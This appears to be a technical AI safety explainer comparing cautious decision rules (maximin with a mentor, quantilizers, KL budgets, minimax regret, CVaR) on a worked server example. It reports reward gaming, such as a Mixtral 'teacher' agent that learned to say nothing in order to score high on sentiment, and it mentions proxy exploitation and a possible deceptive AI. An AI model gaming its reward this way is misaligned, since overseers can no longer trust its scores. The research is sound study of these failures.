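A waiting agent gathers no evidence about the actions it avoids, so even a good rule for narrowing the credal set may have no data to use. Cohen and Hutter gave their agent a mentor partly because pessimism discourages exploration. At each step, the agent computes the highest worst-case value any of its own plans can achieve. If that value is zero, the lowest possible in their setting, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

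That rule applies only when every plan looks as bad as possible. If waiting has a small guaranteed value, Y is above zero and the agent could still wait forever. The agent therefore also defers when the mentor might do much better. It samples a world model and a mentor model from its current beliefs and computes X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It defers if X is greater than Y plus a random positive number. Suppose waiting gives a Y of 0.2 and the sampled models give an X of 0.7. If the random number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent defers whenever it is below 0.5, which is a quarter of the time.

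The agent also learns from the mentor's actions, such as the 100 successful routine jobs that ended its waiting in the earlier example. Cohen and Hutter prove that Y is zero only finitely many times if the true model is on the agent's list and the real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

With a mentor, the agent is no longer paralysed, but it depends on another person or system. In the formal setting, the mentor chooses within the same step, whereas a human operator might take an hour to answer, and the servers would have to wait. If waiting is dangerous, deferring to a slow mentor is dangerous too.

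The mentor's habits can also limit a very pessimistic agent. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent avoids every action the mentor would never take, provided that the agent's models can represent which actions those are. If the technicians never use the novel shortcut, the agent probably won't either, even when the shortcut would be safe.

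## What goes wrong when a quantile or KL budget is set badly?

A very pessimistic maximin agent can be limited by its mentor's habits. A soft optimizer has the same problem if its quantile or KL budget is too tight. If the budget is too loose, the optimizer can exploit errors in its proxy or in its model of the people it imitates.

### When good actions are rare

On the servers, a quantilizer with q = 1 earned 1.86 instead of the 3.72 available at q = 0.5. The loss was no larger because the technicians already did useful work half the time. Suppose instead that an agent looks for new drugs by sampling from a model of what chemists propose, and only one proposal in a million works. Even if the proxy ranks that proposal first, a quantilizer can make it at most 1/q times as likely:

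| q | Chance of choosing the useful proposal | Most that average harm can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.00001 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 times |
| 0.000001 | Certain | 1,000,000 times |

A quantilizer with a moderate q does not find the proposal, and at a q small enough to find it, the bound on harm gives little assurance. If a sample from the base distribution causes a disaster with probability p, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most p/q. For this bound to be below 1 per cent at q = 10⁻⁶, p must be below 10⁻⁸. A designer whose only evidence is a log with no disasters would need about 300 million entries to be 95 per cent confident that p is that low.

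The useful proposal may well be harmless, but with a weak bound, the agent's safety depends on what the proxy ranks first, almost as it would for an ordinary maximizer. MIRI worries that an agent that settles for good enough results might build a maximizer to get them. A quantilizer avoids this if such plans are rare enough under the base distribution. If one plan in a million hands the task to a maximizer, a q of 0.1 limits the chance of choosing that plan to 1 in 100,000, while a q of 10⁻⁶ lets the agent choose it every time.

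Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since finding one action in the top millionth takes about a million draws. Those draws provide only about 20 bits of selection. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay about quantilizers built from models that imitate human text, suggests that a developer would probably do better by training a bigger model for longer.

Improving the base distribution often helps more than lowering q. If a coffee-making robot samples from random motor commands, nearly every sample just makes it twitch on the floor. If it instead imitates people who steer it with a joystick and succeed half the time, a q of 0.25 is enough, provided the proxy scores successes above failures. For a language model, the essay's example is a prompt that asks for the work of an unusually capable person. This makes good answers more common, but it can also make harmful ones more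 common, such as a brilliant invention with terrible side effects. The bound on expected harm, which is 1/q times the average harm under the base distribution, then rises too.

A policy limited by a KL budget can choose rare good actions much more often than a quantilizer with the same divergence. With a budget of 1.39, the policy can choose a one-in-a-million action about 13 per cent of the time, while the matching quantilizer, with q = 0.25, chooses it four times in a million. But the KL-limited policy can choose a one-in-a-million disaster just as often if the proxy ranks it first.

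### Heavy-tailed proxy error

A small KL budget puts a firm limit on the proxy gain when the proxy's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavier tails in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are an example.

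They prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the base distribution and has a finite average, some policy reaches any average proxy score within any positive KL budget. The policy comes from a short construction:

1. Pick a high score t, and let F(t) be the chance that an action from the base distribution scores above t.
2. Raise this chance to c/t, where c is any fixed number below t, by making every action that scores above t more likely by the same factor. Make all other actions slightly less likely.
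3. The actions above t now contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average score. They contributed almost nothing before, because the average was finite.
4. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln((c/t)/F(t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

Suppose that F(t) = 1/t² for scores above 1, which gives the base distribution an average score of 2, and take c = 10:

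| t | Chance of exceeding t, base | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Average proxy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 21.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 22.0 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 22.0 | 0.011 |

The average score is about eleven times the base average in every row, but the budget needed to reach it falls with each row. If the extreme scores come from error, the higher average brings no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

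The theorem proves less than its name suggests. If the true value has light tails, a policy that barely diverges from the base distribution has almost the same average true value, so the agent achieves nothing but does little damage. Serious damage requires a hidden cost with heavy tails. Applying the same construction to that cost instead of the score gives a policy that does arbitrarily large average harm within any KL budget.

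A quantilizer's ceiling blocks the policy in the last row, which makes some actions 100,000 times as likely. But a quantilizer with a tiny q can still do badly when errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the chosen actions falls back to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises. In that case, a designer who keeps lowering q ends up with actions no better on average than those from imitating the base distribution, and with a much weaker bound on harm.

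If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the result reverses. Relaxing the KL penalty then increases the average true value without limit. Independence matters here. In one of the paper's examples, the true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. Yet extreme scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors, so stricter selection stops improving the true value. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because answers near the top of the middling range need a smaller error to pass the threshold.)

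They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random sequences with two open reward models, and used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Starling's scores looked roughly normal for the chat model's sequences but were ambiguous for random text. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit with only a small KL divergence. Producing the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have used 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by about 0.02.

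These results suggest that the theorem didn't describe those models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. A designer can prevent the problem by capping the score, but the cap may introduce a new proxy error. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to keep an enormous loss from growing.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

An agent can stay close to a learned imitation of trusted people while doing things that the people never would.

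Training an imitator keeps people's divergence from the imitator small. This penalizes the imitator severely for ruling out something people do, but only slightly for leaving some probability on something they never do. The agent's KL budget instead limits the agent's divergence from the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that both divergences can be as small as the designer likes while the agent's divergence from people is infinite. If the technicians never use the shortcut and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 per cent, the technicians' divergence from the imitator can be as low as 0.01. Within a KL budget of 0.693, the agent could still take the shortcut about 28 per cent of the time.

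The paper's main theorem shows that better imitation doesn't solve this problem, since even an ideal Bayesian imitator has it. This imitator considers every computable model of the technicians and gives simpler models more weight. For any simple event that has never happened, such as the job counter passing one million, the imitator also considers a twin of each model. The twin makes the same predictions as the original until the event, and afterwards predicts behaviour that nearly maximizes the agent's proxy.

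The twin's program is longer because it must also specify the event, the proxy and a search for a good policy. If it needs Δ extra bits, the twin has at least 2^−Δ of the original model's weight. Earlier data cannot reduce that share, because the two have made the same predictions. When the counter passes one million, the agent can switch to nearly maximizing its proxy, and its divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

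The twin resembles the gloomy copy in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem but has the opposite effect. One gloomy copy can stop a maximin agent's plan, but an imitator averages over its models, so even a twin with little weight leaves the dangerous behaviour possible.

With Δ = 100, the agent needs a lifetime budget of about 69 nats. Even a limit of 0.01 nats per decision adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 decisions. More training data helps only by including simple events that had not happened before. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event that has still not happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

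The researchers tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher and earned reward for positive sentiment in the replies of a student, played by a copy of Mixtral. The unmodified model was also the base distribution. The researchers gave the agent a hard KL limit because a fixed penalty had failed in their trials. The penalty was either too weak once the agent found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the agent never learned anything.

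With a KL budget of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments), the agent, acting as a teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and silence from the teacher made further silence likely. The agent used much of its budget to start this pattern and almost none to continue it. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy less reliably. A budget of 10 nats lets a policy make a pattern about 22,000 times as likely, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations went like this.

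GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the unmodified model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents 85 per cent of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agents 89 per cent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often and the 20-nat agents gave them more often, even though the budget per token was smaller. A developer should therefore limit the divergence of the whole conversation rather than the average per token.

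The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator into a simple pattern unlike human behaviour with little KL divergence. It doesn't test whether near-maximal behaviour is simple in general, and its evidence comes from six trained agents and a deliberately crude reward.

Using a learned imitator also changes a quantilizer's guarantee, because the 1/q bound multiplies the imitator's average harm instead of that of the people it imitates. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that a small q may select text that no human would write, such as the output of a deceptive AI posing as a capable scientist. The 1/q limit on how much any probability can rise still helps. If the imitator gives some lifelong course of action a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a quantilizer over whole lifetimes with q = 0.1 can raise that at most tenfold, whereas a policy with the same KL divergence from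 the imitator, 2.30 nats, can follow it about 3.5 per cent of the time.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes a pessimistic imitator as a remedy, which combines both ways of making an agent cautious. The imitator keeps a credal set of models of the trusted person, using the same α rule as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. Suppose one model gives waiting a probability of 0.5, the routine job 0.4 and the ambitious job 0.1, while another gives waiting 0.5, the routine job 0.45 and the shortcut 0.05. The imitator then gives waiting 0.5, the routine job 0.4, and the other two actions zero. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.1.

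If the true model is in the set, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the real person. If the set is very wide, though, every action may have zero probability, so the agent can only ask. Earlier work on this imitator proved that the sum of its cubed probabilities of asking is finite over infinite time, so requests eventually become rare. The remedy remains theoretical because nobody has yet found a practical way to build the imitator for large models.

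### Many decisions

A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. When it makes T decisions separately, these limits multiply to (1/q)ᵀ, so at q = 0.5, thirty decisions can make a particular sequence about a billion times as likely.

Even a mild q can fail when harm depends on a combination of actions, as a thought experiment from early work on quantilizers shows. A trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted behaviour is to choose between them at random with equal probability. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. If q = 0.5 is applied to each trade, the agent can choose every trade freely, because doubling a probability of one half makes it certain. It can therefore write any program that fits in a million bits, including a dangerous one.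 Someone who assumed that each trade caused its own separate harm would calculate that the agent was at most twice as harmful as random trading.

Quantilizing a whole plan limits the multiplication of harm to 1/q but gives up much of the gain in score. Suppose each decision is to pick a number between 0 and 1, which is its score, and trusted people pick uniformly at random. For two decisions at q = 0.125, quantilizing each separately gives an average total score of 1.88 and can multiply harm by up to 64. Quantilizing the two decisions together gives an average of 1.67 and can multiply harm by at most 8. The difference in score is much larger for long plans. For a hundred decisions at q = 0.1, quantilizing each separately gives an average of 95, while quantilizing the whole plan gives about 55, not much above the base distribution's average of 50.

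The designer also needs a base distribution over whole plans, and a log contains far fewer plans than decisions. A log of 10,000 decisions contains only 100 separate plans of 100 decisions each, so the top tenth is ten plans. If the agent quantilizes whole policies, which specify what to do in every situation that might arise, the log provides even less evidence, because it covers only the situations that did arise.

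### Quantilal control

Kosoy's *quantilal control* is an intermediate approach for an agent that acts repeatedly. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, nonnegative penalty P(s). The designer assumes that the average penalty under a trusted policy σ is at most η.

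Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, giving less weight to later steps if the designer discounts the future. The quantilal policy has the best guarantee against the worst possible penalty:

$$\max_\pi\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Z_\pi}[R(s)]-\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}\right)$$

This has the same form as the guarantee for a single decision, but with time spent in states instead of probabilities of actions. Suppose the trusted team runs the servers normally 90 per cent of the time, earning 5 per day, and near full capacity 10 per cent of the time, earning 8, and the agent can choose any split between the two. Running near capacity all the time raises that state's share tenfold, so it guarantees 8 − 10η. Copying the team guarantees 5.3 − η. The agent should run near capacity if η is below 0.3 and copy the team if η is above 0.3. It can multiply the average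 hidden cost by at most ten, however many days it runs.

The factor stays at ten because of a *cost-independence* assumption, under which the hidden cost is a sum of penalties for individual states and no penalty depends on how the agent reached the state. This assumption excludes the trading example unless the designer includes the whole record of trades in the state. Even thirty trades would then require about a billion states, and the trusted policy would almost never visit any particular one.

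Under the assumption, quantilal control is practical for small models. Kosoy gives an algorithm that finds a quantilal policy in polynomial time. With the usual geometric discounting, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to randomise. But the agent has to know the transition probabilities. An error in them can make it miscalculate how often it will visit a dangerous state, whereas a one-shot quantilizer's bound holds however wrong the proxy's predictions are. Kosoy left the case where the agent must learn its environment to later work.

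### When every high-scoring action is costly

Sometimes no setting works because the proxy rewards the wrong thing everywhere. Suppose every action on the servers does hidden harm equal to twice its payoff, so its true value is the payoff with the sign reversed. The quantilizer's true value is then −10 at q = 0.01, −8.20 at q = 0.1, −5.64 at q = 0.5 and −2.82 at q = 1. The best setting is q = 1, where the agent only imitates the base distribution, and even that is worse than switching it off. A positive guarantee requires the base distribution's average hidden harm, k, to be below 2.82. Here k is 5.64, so a designer with an accurate estimate of k could have seen the problem in advance.

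A proxy that works well on ordinary actions may not be enough either. MIRI's announcement notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 50 and the other half a hidden harm of 50. These cancel out on average, so the people who take these actions do no net harm. But the top tenth by proxy score could all be harmful, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then do 50 worth of harm each time.

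### Failures that nobody notices

A maximin agent with too wide a credal set usually stops working, and its operators can see that the jobs aren't getting done. A quantilizer with q too close to 1 still does the work the technicians used to do, so its operators can't tell from its behaviour that it would have found something better with a lower q.

A soft optimizer with too much freedom may be even harder to catch. The policy in the last row of the heavy-tail table picks an extreme action only once in a thousand decisions, so a tester who reads 100 of its outputs has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no extreme actions. Its high average score and tiny KL divergence both look reassuring. The silent teacher also stayed within its budget while its reward rose, and the problem was obvious only in the transcripts.

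Maximin can fail without visible signs. The server agent whose models all underestimated the shortcut's risk kept working while losing an average of 10 per decision.

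## Do minimax regret and other decision rules avoid the paralysis?

Maximin looks at how badly each action could turn out, but not at what the agent might miss by waiting. Minimax regret counts both. For each model in the credal set, the agent compares an action with the best action available under that model. The shortfall is the action's *regret*, and the agent picks the action whose largest regret over the set is smallest:

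$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \max_{\nu\in\kappa}\left(\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_\nu[r\mid a']-\mathbb{E}_\nu[r\mid a]\right)$$

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, credit the rule to Leonard Savage's work of 1951.

### The rule on the four server actions

In the server example, one failure probability s, somewhere between 0 and w, drives the risks of all the actions. Each action's regret is then largest at one end of the range, so the agent only has to compare s = 0 with s = w. With w = 0.1 the figures are:

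| Action | Value if s = 0 | Regret | Value if s = 0.1 | Regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Routine job | 5 | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ambitious job | 8 | 2 | −32 | 32 | 32 |
| Novel shortcut | 10 | 0 | −90 | 90 | 90 |

The agent does the routine job, while a maximin agent with the same set would wait. As w grows, the choice changes where a riskier action's regret at s = w overtakes a safer action's regret at s = 0:

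- The shortcut and the ambitious job tie when 1,600w − 2 = 2, so w = 0.0025.
- The ambitious and routine jobs tie when 300w − 3 = 5, so w is about 0.027.
- The routine job ties with waiting when 100w − 5 = 10, so w = 0.15.

Now suppose that each action's failure probability can vary independently, up to w for the routine job, 4w for the ambitious job and 20w for the shortcut. This makes the set rectangular, and most of the benefit disappears:

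| Change of action | Maximin | Minimax regret, one shared s | Minimax regret, independent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut to ambitious job | 0.00125 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Ambitious to routine job | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| Routine job to waiting | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

With independent risks, the set includes a model in which the routine job is as dangerous as possible and the shortcut is perfectly safe. The routine job's largest regret is therefore 10 − (5 − 100w), and the ambitious job's is 10 − (8 − 400w). The agent subtracts each action's worst-case value from the same 10, so it ranks waiting and the two jobs exactly as maximin does. Minimax regret helps when the risks of several actions depend on one unknown, such as a shared s, because any model that makes the routine job dangerous then makes the shortcut far more dangerous, and the agent never compares the job at its worst with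 the shortcut at its best.

Minimax regret also does better than maximin when the credal set includes the model in which every action, including waiting, is certain to fail. That model led the maximin agent to take the shortcut. The regrets under it are 10, 5, 2 and 0, the same as at s = 0, so adding it changes neither the largest regrets nor the minimax-regret agent's choice.

Minimax regret triples the width at which the server agent stops working, though that factor depends on the payoffs in the example. The designer still has to choose w. At w = 0.2 the agent waits under either rule, even if the routine job is safe.

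Randomising would prevent a complete stop. At w = 0.15, an agent that does the routine job two times in three and otherwise waits has a maximum regret of 6.7, compared with 10 for either action alone. Even at w = 1, the best mixture is to wait nine times in ten and take the shortcut one time in ten, which is hardly reassuring.

### Options the agent doesn't take

Under minimax regret, an option can change the agent's choice even though the agent never takes it. If the shortcut is removed from the servers and w is 0.14, waiting has a largest regret of 8, from missing the ambitious job, and the routine job has a largest regret of 9, so the agent waits. If the shortcut is available, waiting's largest regret rises to 10, so the agent does the routine job. The agent doesn't take the shortcut because its largest regret is 90.

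A worse case is adding a gamble that pays 110 if s is exactly zero and loses 200 otherwise. The largest regrets of the other actions, at s = 0, become 110 for waiting, 105 for the routine job, 102 for the ambitious job and 100 for the shortcut. The gamble has a regret of about 210 if s is slightly above zero. The agent therefore takes the shortcut at every positive width, including widths at which it would otherwise wait. Anyone who can add options to the agent's list could use this to steer it. Maximin doesn't have this weakness, because an action's worst-case value doesn't depend on what else is available.

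The rule also limits how far the agent falls short of the best action, whereas a designer whose main concern is disaster needs a limit on how bad the outcome is. With a shared s and w = 0.14, the routine job could fail 14 per cent of the time and lose 9 on average, and the agent accepts this to avoid possibly missing a gain of 10. The same reasoning applies at higher stakes. If an action might earn a million or lose 900,000, a regret-minimiser prefers it to doing nothing, whereas a maximin agent does nothing. One could fairly reply that the designer should have scored a ruinous loss as worse than −900,000, but then safety depends on the scale of the rewards, and an error in that scale is a proxy error.

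### Planning over many steps

An agent that acts repeatedly has to compare whole policies, which makes regret much harder to compute. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) study agents that know the possible states and actions but are unsure of the costs and transition probabilities. The credal set is a finite list of complete models. A policy's regret under one model is its expected cost minus the expected cost of the best policy for that model, and they look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models.

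They originally claimed an efficient exact method for rectangular sets. Rigter withdrew the claim in his thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), which reports that the method isn't exact even for those sets. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that finding the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, so probably no algorithm can solve every case exactly in polynomial time.

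Rectangular sets make maximin easier to compute, but not regret, because the best policy under a model depends on what the model predicts everywhere. Maximin can be hard too. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites proofs that, without any assumption about the set, even computing the worst case of one policy is NP-hard. Regret is most useful when the set isn't rectangular, which is also when both rules are hard to compute.

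In Rigter and colleagues' practical method, an imagined opponent keeps one model for n steps, then may switch to another. With n = 1, the opponent can combine the worst parts of all the models. As n grows, it must keep each model for longer, which is closer to reality, where only one model is true. Multiplying n by a whole number never raises the method's upper bound on maximum regret, but the time needed to solve each n-step problem can grow exponentially with n.

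The researchers tried this on three simulated problems: choosing among three treatments for a patient over a week, crossing terrain with hidden swamps and obstacles, and steering an underwater glider through the Norwegian Sea. Each credal set held 15 models, except the glider's, which held 12 hourly forecasts of ocean currents. The method generally had a lower maximum regret than the alternatives, including maximin planning, and improved as n rose. An exact search over simple fixed policies also did well, but couldn't finish the medical problems within the 600-second limit.

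These results are good evidence that the algorithm reduces maximum regret, but weak evidence that designers should want to reduce it, because the researchers also scored the policies by maximum regret, which a maximin planner doesn't try to minimise.

Their tests on new models are more useful for someone choosing a credal set. In the medical problem, the researchers scored each method between 0 and 1, where 1 was the worst method's maximum regret. The method with the best average on the original 15 models scored 0.497 on those models and 0.625 on 100 newly drawn models. Another method scored 0.529 on the original models but had the best score on the new ones, 0.574. So a policy that fits a short list of models very closely may be less robust to models outside it.

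### Training against the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply minimax regret when training an agent, instead of when it chooses an action, to prevent *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one of their environments, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to run to the corner does almost as well in training as one that seeks the cheese, but it fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

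Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a share α of the training mazes has the cheese away from the corner, and training stops within ε of the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no more than ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the corner. They also prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the minimum is within ε of the best possible average reward on any mix of the same mazes. A corner-seeking policy with a large regret on any maze can't meet this condition, however rare that maze is in training.

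The guarantee is stronger than any the server agent can get, because the mouse can see the maze. One policy can do the best thing in every maze, so the smallest maximum regret is zero. The server agent can't see s, and at w = 0.1 its best action still has a regret of 5.

In the experiments, an adversary looked for mazes on which the current policy had high regret, and the agent trained more on those. In two of the three environments, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the mazes revealed the difference between the two goals. In the third, the threshold was about 1 per cent. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1 per cent of the mazes revealed the difference. The strongest method, which used the exact best score for each maze and could edit mazes to make similar ones, learned the right goal in all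 three environments even when one maze in 100,000 revealed it.

A designer usually can't compute the best possible score exactly, so the other version estimated it from the highest score the agent had ever achieved in that maze. This failed in an environment where the agent had to collect keys to open chests. The agent rarely got a high score by chance in the revealing mazes, so the estimates of their regret were too low, and the most flexible regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

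The researchers also replaced regret with maximin, so that the adversary looked for mazes with the lowest reward. It filled its list mostly with unsolvable mazes, in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training mixes, about 80 per cent of the list was unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary training mazes. The agents learned almost nothing, even about ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has the lowest possible reward but zero regret, so a regret-based adversary would not favour it. This contrast is the clearest experimental evidence that minimax regret can avoid a form of paralysis.

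The method still needs either a revealing maze in the training set or an adversary that can create one. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, so it doesn't fix proxy error there.

### A different benchmark with the same name

Learning theorists who work on infra-Bayesianism also prove bounds on "regret", but they compare the agent with a different benchmark. In Kosoy and Pathak (2026), *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. An adversary picks the true hypothesis h* at the start, and in each round it may pick any distribution from that hypothesis's credal set for the chosen arm x. Write v*(x) for the lowest expected reward of arm x under h*, and V* for the highest of these values over all arms. The regret after T rounds is

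$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\right]$$

where y_t is the outcome in round t. The benchmark V* is what a maximin agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis, not what the best arm would really have earned.

Suppose the true hypothesis is that s lies between 0 and 0.06. The server agent's guaranteed value is then zero, which it gets by waiting. If it waits forever, its regret in this sense is zero, even if s is really 0.01 and it gives up 4 per decision by not doing the routine job. A bound on this kind of regret therefore guarantees that the agent will learn which hypothesis is true, but doesn't guarantee that it will do any work.

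Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a class of problems in which each hypothesis fixes some linear relations between the arm and the average outcome. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the regret per round falls towards zero, and no algorithm can do much better. They also show that several small extensions of the class are NP-hard.

### A test for rules that would replace maximin

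Kosoy has proposed a test that any replacement for maximin in infra-Bayesianism should pass: an agent must be able to learn under it. Let D be a rule that scores the credal set of outcomes to which a policy leads, over a short stretch of steps drawn at random from the agent's future. The number γ says how much the future counts and approaches 1 for a very patient agent. A class of hypotheses is learnable under D if there are policies π_γ, chosen without knowing the true hypothesis Λ, for which

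$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\left(\max_\pi D_\gamma(\Lambda,\pi)-D_\gamma(\Lambda,\pi_\gamma)\right)=0$$

holds for every Λ in the class. In words, a patient enough agent scores almost as well as one that knew the truth from the beginning.

Maximin and a weighted average of the best and worst cases both pass the test for a natural class of finite environments in which the agent can always get back to any earlier situation. Rules that never give a wider credal set a lower score also seem to pass, but an agent that uses one can assume that everything it doesn't know will turn out in its favour. The test isn't trivial, because a rule that adds the worst cases of two different reward functions fails in general.

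Kosoy leaves open whether any other continuous rule passes. If none does, that would be a new argument for maximin and closely related rules. The test as stated doesn't cover minimax regret, because D scores only the chosen policy's outcomes, while regret also depends on what other policies would have achieved under the same model.

### Mixing the best case with the worst

The weighted average that passes Kosoy's test is an old rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. Its parameter t runs from 0, which is maximin, to 1, where the agent looks only at the best case:

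$$H_t(a)=t\max_{\nu\in\kappa}\mathbb{E}_\nu[r\mid a]+(1-t)\min_{\nu\in\kappa}\mathbb{E}_\nu[r\mid a]$$

In the server example, the best case is always s = 0. The routine job therefore scores 5 − 100(1 − t)w, the same score maximin would give it with a width of (1 − t)w. This equivalence also holds for the other actions as long as none is certain to fail. With t = 0.5, the agent waits when w is above 0.1 instead of 0.05. The designer now chooses both t and w, but in this example only the product (1 − t)w affects what the agent does.

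A large t causes a different problem. If the set is so wide that every job is certain to fail in its worst case, each job loses the same 100(1 − t), so the ranking depends on the payoffs. Above t = 0.9 the shortcut's score stays positive, so the agent never waits, and with a very wide set it takes the shortcut.

*Maximality*, a more permissive rule with no extra parameter, rejects an action only if some other action is better under every model in the set. Once w is above 0.05, the agent isn't paralysed, but the rule no longer helps it choose among the four server actions. None of them is worse than another under every model, so the rule permits all four, including the shortcut.

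### Using the posterior instead of a cut-off

Some rules keep every model and use its posterior weight. The four models in the earlier example have failure probabilities of 0.001, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.08 and posterior weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. V_i(a) is the expected value of action a under model i, and p_i is the model's weight. An ordinary Bayesian agent chooses the ambitious job because its average value is 4.4, compared with 4.1 for the routine job.

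*Smooth ambiguity aversion* penalises an action whose expected value varies a lot between models. The agent transforms each V_i(a) with a curve that counts losses more heavily than gains of the same size, then takes the average. With an exponential curve the score is

$$S_\theta(a)=-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\sum_i p_i\,e^{-\theta V_i(a)}$$

The parameter θ is the agent's aversion to ambiguity. As θ approaches zero the agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian, and as θ grows it approaches maximin over every model with positive weight. This score also equals the lowest average over all reweightings of the posterior, after adding to each average a penalty of 1/θ times the KL divergence from the original weights. The designer therefore chooses the size of a penalty instead of a credal-set width.

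A *percentile* rule sets aside a share α of the posterior and maximises the value that the agent reaches under the rest:

$$P_\alpha(a)=\max\{\,y:\ \Pr(V_i(a)\ge y)\ge 1-\alpha\,\}$$

In the server example, the percentile rule gives the same choices as the β rule with β = 1 − α, except for ties at the cut-offs, because the least probable models are also the worst. In general, the β rule drops the least probable models, while a percentile rule drops the worst models for each action. Under both rules, the size of the loss a dropped model predicts has no effect. If the worst model has a weight of 0.049, a 5 per cent percentile rule drops it whether it predicts a loss of 10 or 10 million.

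*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, averages over the worst share α instead of discarding it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(a)=\min_{q}\sum_i q_i V_i(a),\qquad 0\le q_i\le\frac{p_i}{\alpha},\quad \sum_i q_i=1$$

This is maximin over a credal set in which no model is more than 1/α times as likely as it is under the posterior. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes the same structure for a known environment, where an opponent can make any sequence of events up to 1/α times as likely. A quantilizer has the same kind of ceiling, but it limits how likely the agent can make an action rather than how likely an opponent can make a misfortune.

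The agent's choices under the three rules are:

| Rule | Waits | Routine job | Ambitious job | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ambiguity | θ above 0.99 | θ from 0.012 to 0.99 | θ below 0.012 | Never |
| Percentile | α below 0.05 | α from 0.05 to 0.2 | α from 0.2 to 0.5 | α above 0.5 |
| CVaR | α below 0.1 | α from 0.1 to 0.89 | α above 0.89 | Never |

All three rules still require the designer to choose how cautious to be. But they make the choice less abrupt when the designer trusts the posterior because, except under the percentile rule, a disastrous but improbable model lowers an action's score in proportion to its weight.

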